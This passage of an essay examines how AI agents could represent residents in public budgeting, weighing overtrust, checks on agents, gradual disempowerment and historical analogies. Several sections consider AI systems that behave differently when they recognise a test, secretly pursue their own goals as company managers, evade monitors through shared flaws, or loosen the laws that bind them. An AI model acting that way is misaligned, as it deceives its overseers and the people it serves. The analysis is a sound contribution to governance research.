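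Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The interviews usually ended on a success because participants kept adjusting the agent until it gave an answer they liked. People also tend to find general statements about themselves strikingly accurate, as with horoscopes, and to value things they helped make. Some of the agents' answers were more considerate than the participant's own. One participant wanted to tie cheaper energy for poor households to the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer included the concern that some households would struggle to change their habits, and the participant decided that it had captured the participant's view "very, very cleverly".

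The study had 12 participants and used one model, so it can't show how common overtrust is. People's views on unfamiliar subjects also change, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. Still, the agents resembled one another much more than the participants did. No participant could see this from their own agent alone, but an ombudsman who compared hundreds of agents could. The ombudsman could also show each resident how her agent had answered questions she hadn't helped it prepare for.

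### Reasons, outcomes and incentives

Checking a representative's reasons is the best method when possible, because it can catch a mistake before anyone suffers. Closed hearings and rate cases both depend on it. With a superhuman agent, people could check only parts of the reasoning, such as the number of births the agent assumed. As Rost points out, any other check that requires the same understanding would fail too.

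People can check a decision's outcomes without understanding the reasons for it, but they need a measure, a comparison and time. The region could test an agent sooner by giving it practice budgets with deliberate faults, such as a ward closure based on false birth figures. If the agent found 45 of 50 faults, residents would have some evidence that it was competent and willing to object. But people can only plant faults they can think of, and an agent that recognised a practice budget might behave differently with a real one.

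Incentives are the easiest of the three to check before the agent has made any decisions. Residents could choose the supplier themselves, pay it a fixed fee and replace it without having to prove a fault. This would deal with the main complaint about asbestos representatives, but it would work less well for the AI system than for the company that supplies it. A lawyer's likely motives, such as money and reputation, are familiar. An AI system may have picked up an aim in training that its makers never intended, so an honest supplier could unknowingly provide a disloyal agent.

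The region should use all three, and rely most on outcomes and incentives, because those checks can still work when nobody understands the budget. They would probably expose an agent that was lazy, badly informed or built to please the authority. They would be much less likely to expose a bad trade that had small effects. Suppose the woman's agent saved the night shift by accepting a change that doubled the risk of a rare complication, from one birth in 1,000 to two. Her town has 400 births a year, so the expected number of cases would rise from about two every five years to about four. She would be pleased to have kept the ward, and the town's own figures might not show the increase for decades.

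## What protects people who have lost their bargaining power

Even if the pregnant woman's agent passes every check, the regional government could stop paying for it because the agent keeps finding mistakes. Today she and her neighbours could vote that government out, go on strike, or move away and take their taxes with them. People who aren't yet born can do none of this, and Hungary and Israel weakened or closed the offices that spoke for them within a few years of creating them. If AI takes over most work, living adults could end up in a similar position, with representatives whose powers depend on the goodwill of governments that no longer need their citizens.

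### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. This need protects people, in addition to the some direct control they have through voting and shopping. Even a dictator has a reason to keep schools and hospitals open, because sick and uneducated workers don't produce much to tax.

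AI could gradually remove institutions' need for people. As AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more jobs, including managing companies and advising ministers, any company or country that keeps relying on people falls behind its rivals. Most therefore switch to AI, even if nobody wants people to lose influence. An institution that can manage without people loses little by neglecting them. People may still vote, but a government that doesn't depend on their work, money or cooperation has less to fear if it ignores the result.

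Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in others. People may find it harder to use politics to correct the economy, because companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby for favourable laws, and AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, without any AI system ever trying to seize power.

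A region's financial incentive to keep a maternity ward open depends on where its revenue comes from. Suppose closing the ward drives away 1,000 families who each pay £5,000 a year in regional taxes. If the region is funded by those taxes, it loses £5 million a year, which may be more than the closure saves. If it is funded by a levy on data centres, it loses no revenue and no longer has to pay for the families' health care.

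Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to scenarios like this one, in which every change makes the next one worse and hardly anybody fights back. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of AI could set off strikes, bans and new political movements long before AI can do most jobs.

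Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. But people who resist usually need something to withhold. A midwives' strike is powerful because nobody else can safely deliver the babies, and it would achieve much less if machines could do it too. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while people still have the power to insist on lasting protections.

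### What oil money does to governments

Nobody can yet study a country where AI has replaced most taxpayers, but some governments already get most of their money from oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. According to the theory of the political resource curse, such a government can keep taxes low, buy support and pay the army well, so it has less need to share power.

Most research supports some version of this. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites a statistical analysis of 29 studies, which concluded that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that oil-rich countries differed from others in ways that would have made them undemocratic anyway. When they used data going back to 1800 and allowed for lasting differences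 between countries, they found no general resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, but governments then took over the industry or negotiated better terms. This timing fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because the difference appeared after more of the money began reaching governments.

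The effect also seems to work in reverse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about nine points out of 100, relative to the trend among these oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy and competitive elections became more common. These countries were still much less democratic than countries without oil, but their people seem to have regained some influence when their governments had less oil money.

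Other researchers think the curse is much narrower. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Indonesia and oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and they find signs that oil helped some new democracies survive. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that Guyana's huge oil discovery hasn't transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

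A recent study of Brazil helps reconcile these findings. Brazil shares out offshore oil royalties by a formula that local politicians can't influence, so some towns receive windfalls more or less by chance. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) compared about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped sitting politicians win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. In those places, politicians used it to hire more public employees and spend more on their campaigns.

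There is decent evidence that oil money helps rulers who are already unaccountable, but much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one. This is encouraging for people who want to build protections before AI replaces most workers. However, the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to nurse patients and police the streets, and even a Gulf monarch needs soldiers who will obey orders. AI could eventually replace all these people, so its effect could be much stronger than that of oil.

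*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes rentier states as a warning and urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Gulf citizens often receive generous benefits but have little say over whether the benefits continue. A tax on AI would also leave the government living on AI revenue, which is the situation rentier state theory warns about. People would be better protected if they had a legal claim to the money that politicians couldn't easily cancel.

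### Adults represented without their consent

People have often represented other competent adults without asking them, so history is another source of evidence. When the British Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies in 1765, defenders of the tax said that the colonists had "virtual representation", meaning that members of Parliament looked after everyone's interests, including those of the many people in Britain who couldn't vote.

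In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies*, the Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany called this idea "a mere cob-web". He pointed out that British voters and non-voters paid the same taxes, so a member of Parliament who overtaxed one group would also hurt the other. But a tax on America might cost British voters nothing, and could even save them money. Parliament repealed the tax in 1766, after a colonial boycott hurt British merchants.

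Burke defended virtual representation more carefully in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792). He thought people could be well represented by someone they hadn't chosen, provided that person shared their interests and feelings. But he didn't expect this to last without "a substratum in the actual", meaning some real connection through votes. He was arguing that Irish Catholics should get the vote, because the Protestants in parliament had no such sympathy with them.

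Burke and Dulany both suggest asking whether the people who make a decision will also suffer from it. A region could require its ministers and the budget system's managers to use the same public hospitals as everybody else. This would give them a personal reason to keep the hospitals safe, but it wouldn't work on the AI system, which doesn't need medical care.

English law also let husbands represent their wives. Under the doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal identity merged with her husband's. He was entitled to her earnings, and she generally couldn't make contracts or sue in her own name. In a passage reproduced by Liberty Fund, the philosopher James Mill similarly argued that almost all women could do without the vote because their interests were "involved" in those of their fathers or husbands.

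Anna Doyle Wheeler and William Thompson answered Mill in 1825 with a book, which *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) discusses. They pointed out that Mill wanted elections because people with power over others tend to abuse it, yet he assumed that husbands and fathers would not.

When the writer Caroline Norton's marriage broke down in 1836, her husband used his power as a husband to keep their three sons from her and later to claim the money she earned from her books. Her campaign helped bring about an 1839 law that let mothers ask a court for custody of young children. Parliaments elected entirely by men let wives keep their own earnings in 1870 and gave them full control of their property in 1882.

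Women won these reforms before they could vote, which counts against the bleakest version of the disempowerment thesis. But the reforms took decades, and some of the men who supported them wanted to protect property they had given their daughters. Members of Parliament could also fully understand Norton's complaint. The pregnant woman can describe her 50-minute drive just as clearly, but she can't show that closing the ward was wrong.

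### Two official trusts

After the First World War, the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to Britain, France and several other countries to govern as a "sacred trust of civilisation". Each government had to report every year to a commission in Geneva. The inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. It didn't inspect the territories and couldn't force a government to change anything.

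Australia, Britain and New Zealand mined phosphate on the Pacific island of Nauru and supplied it to their own farmers as fertiliser at well below the world price. The mining continued after the United Nations took over supervision of Nauru from the League of Nations, and it ruined much of the island. The Nauruans had no state that could bring a case until Nauru became independent in 1968. Nauru sued Australia in 1989, and Australia settled four years later for A$107 million.

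The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *The Guardians* (2015) that territories under League of Nations supervision were not governed noticeably better than ordinary colonies. But governments had to defend their conduct in public, which made imperial rule harder to justify. A body that can only demand explanations may therefore have some effect over several decades, but that is too slow to help someone with an urgent need, such as a woman whose baby is due in three months.

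The US government had a much firmer legal duty to Native Americans. Under an 1887 law, it divided tribal land into individual plots and held them in trust for their owners. It leased the land for grazing, logging and oil drilling, and was supposed to pay the income into each owner's account. A 1906 law let officials decide when an owner was competent to do without a trustee.

The government kept such poor records that, a century later, it couldn't work out how much it owed. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996. The courts found that the government had breached its duty, but it fought the case for 13 years before agreeing to a $3.4 billion settlement. About $1.5 billion of this was for the account holders, and most of the rest was to buy small shares in divided plots and transfer them to the tribes.

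Cobell was suing the trustee, which also wrote the laws and kept the records. She made progress because the courts were independent and anyone with her training could see that the accounts didn't add up. If an AI system ran such a trust in ways nobody could follow, the owners might still have the courts but would find it much harder to prove a breach.

### Writing the protection into a constitution

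Constitutional entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. A change might require a two-thirds majority, a referendum or the consent of the people whom the rule protects. For example, under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees. The region could require a referendum before anyone cut the funding for residents' agents. A government that wanted to silence the agents would then have to persuade many more people, and the residents would have time to organise.

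The main weakness of legal protections is that somebody has to enforce them. Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment has prohibited American states from denying people the vote because of their race. Once the federal government largely stopped enforcing it, Southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and violence to keep Black citizens from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment was never repealed, but it became effective again only in the 1960s, after a mass movement had used boycotts and protests to make discrimination harder to maintain.

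If AI systems replaced officials and police, entrenchment would require them to obey the courts even when a minister told them not to, because there might be no human staff left to refuse the minister's order. They would also have to interpret the constitution honestly. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns that AI agents could produce legal rules too quickly for people to keep up, or justify them with reasoning that people can't follow. A government could leave the residents' guarantee in place but let an AI system weaken it with more exceptions than anyone had time to read.

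### Owning the AI companies

People might keep some bargaining power if they owned the businesses that AI systems run. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of company, the A-corp, that an AI system would operate but humans would own. Owners would still receive income from automation after they lost their jobs. With that income, they could pay for lawyers, campaigns or a move to another region, and companies would want them as customers.

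This protection works only for people who own something, so the state would probably have to give everyone a share. Alaska has done something similar with its oil money, paying residents a dividend from a state investment fund almost every year since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so.

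Even full ownership depends on somebody enforcing it. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American landholdings shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. The government sold off land that it called surplus. When it released individual plots from trust, the owners had legal title but little power to defend it, and many soon lost their land to unpaid taxes or dishonest buyers.

Kulveit adds that almost all purely economic solutions do not account for where people's preferences come from. If AI systems shape what people read and watch, they could persuade owners to sell their shares or vote against their own interests.

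Ownership also protects people only if AI managers run companies for their owners and report the results honestly. *How to Count AIs* notes that an AI system may have goals its owner doesn't share, and that the owner is unlikely to let it spend the company's money on them. The system would then have a reason to hide what it was doing, and most shareholders couldn't follow the business well enough to notice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems can own. This would make it harder for them to build up wealth openly, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest manager from secretly spending the company's money on its own goals.

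### Building AI to obey the law

When a government gives an illegal order today, some officials and soldiers refuse. This protection will disappear if obedient machines replace them, so some legal scholars want AI systems to be able to refuse too. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when breaking the law would benefit the people they work for. Under this proposal, if a court ordered the health authority to reopen the maternity ward, the authority couldn't use its budget system to get round the order.

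Kolt reports that telling today's agents to obey the law sometimes improves their behaviour. A superhuman agent would be harder to test, because it might recognise the test or commit only violations that people couldn't detect. An AI system that helps write or enforce the law could also loosen the rules that apply to it. As a mild example of AI involvement in rule-making, Kolt notes that several Claude models helped draft the January 2026 constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. That document didn't include obeying the law among its absolute limits.

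Existing laws may also overlook harm that only AI could cause. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. If the budget system moved 100,000 patients' appointments to a hospital ten miles away, each move would be legal, but together they could leave a town without a working clinic.

A law-following system protects people only as well as the law does. In 1850, such a system would have given Norton's earnings to her husband. Kolt also worries that AI could detect and punish every minor offence, which would leave no room for civil disobedience. Many civil rights protesters in the 1960s deliberately broke segregation laws, and perfect enforcement might have stopped them before they changed anyone's mind.

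This anchor therefore works only if AI systems understand the law, obey it when nobody is watching, and don't use their own influence to rewrite it. Even then, they could stop a government from abolishing the residents' agents illegally but wouldn't stop it from doing so by passing a law.

### Setting AI systems to check one another

The region could also use several AI systems, ideally from different developers, to watch one another. One might run the health budget while others checked for rule violations and could freeze suspicious payments. This resembles the separation of powers between governments, parliaments and courts. No single system would have to be trustworthy as long as the others caught it when it misbehaved.

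But the systems might all make the same mistakes. Kolt expects most AI agents to rely on a handful of underlying models, so agents that look independent may share biases and flaws. Suppose three monitors each miss one bad decision in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad decision in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they all share, about one in 20 gets through, and a fourth monitor with the same flaw would hardly help.

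Even systems with different flaws and goals might not protect people. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals who watched each other closely, and between 1772 and 1795 they preserved the balance of power between them by dividing up Poland until none of it was left. A balance of power protects the parties to it, so rival AI systems could likewise stop each other from becoming too powerful and still agree to neglect the residents.

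At least one of the systems would therefore have to be loyal to the residents, strong enough to block the others, and unwilling to make a deal that harmed the residents. People would also have to identify that system without being able to follow its reasoning.

Rivalry protects ordinary people better when the rivals need their support. In 1867, Britain's Conservatives and Liberals tried to outmanoeuvre each other over electoral reform, and many working men got the vote as a result. The region could let residents choose, every four years, which supplier's system ran the health budget. Suppliers would then have a reason to keep maternity wards safe, at least in towns with enough voters to affect the result. But a government that no longer needed the residents could cancel the vote, unless the courts and the AI systems that carried out its orders refused to let it.
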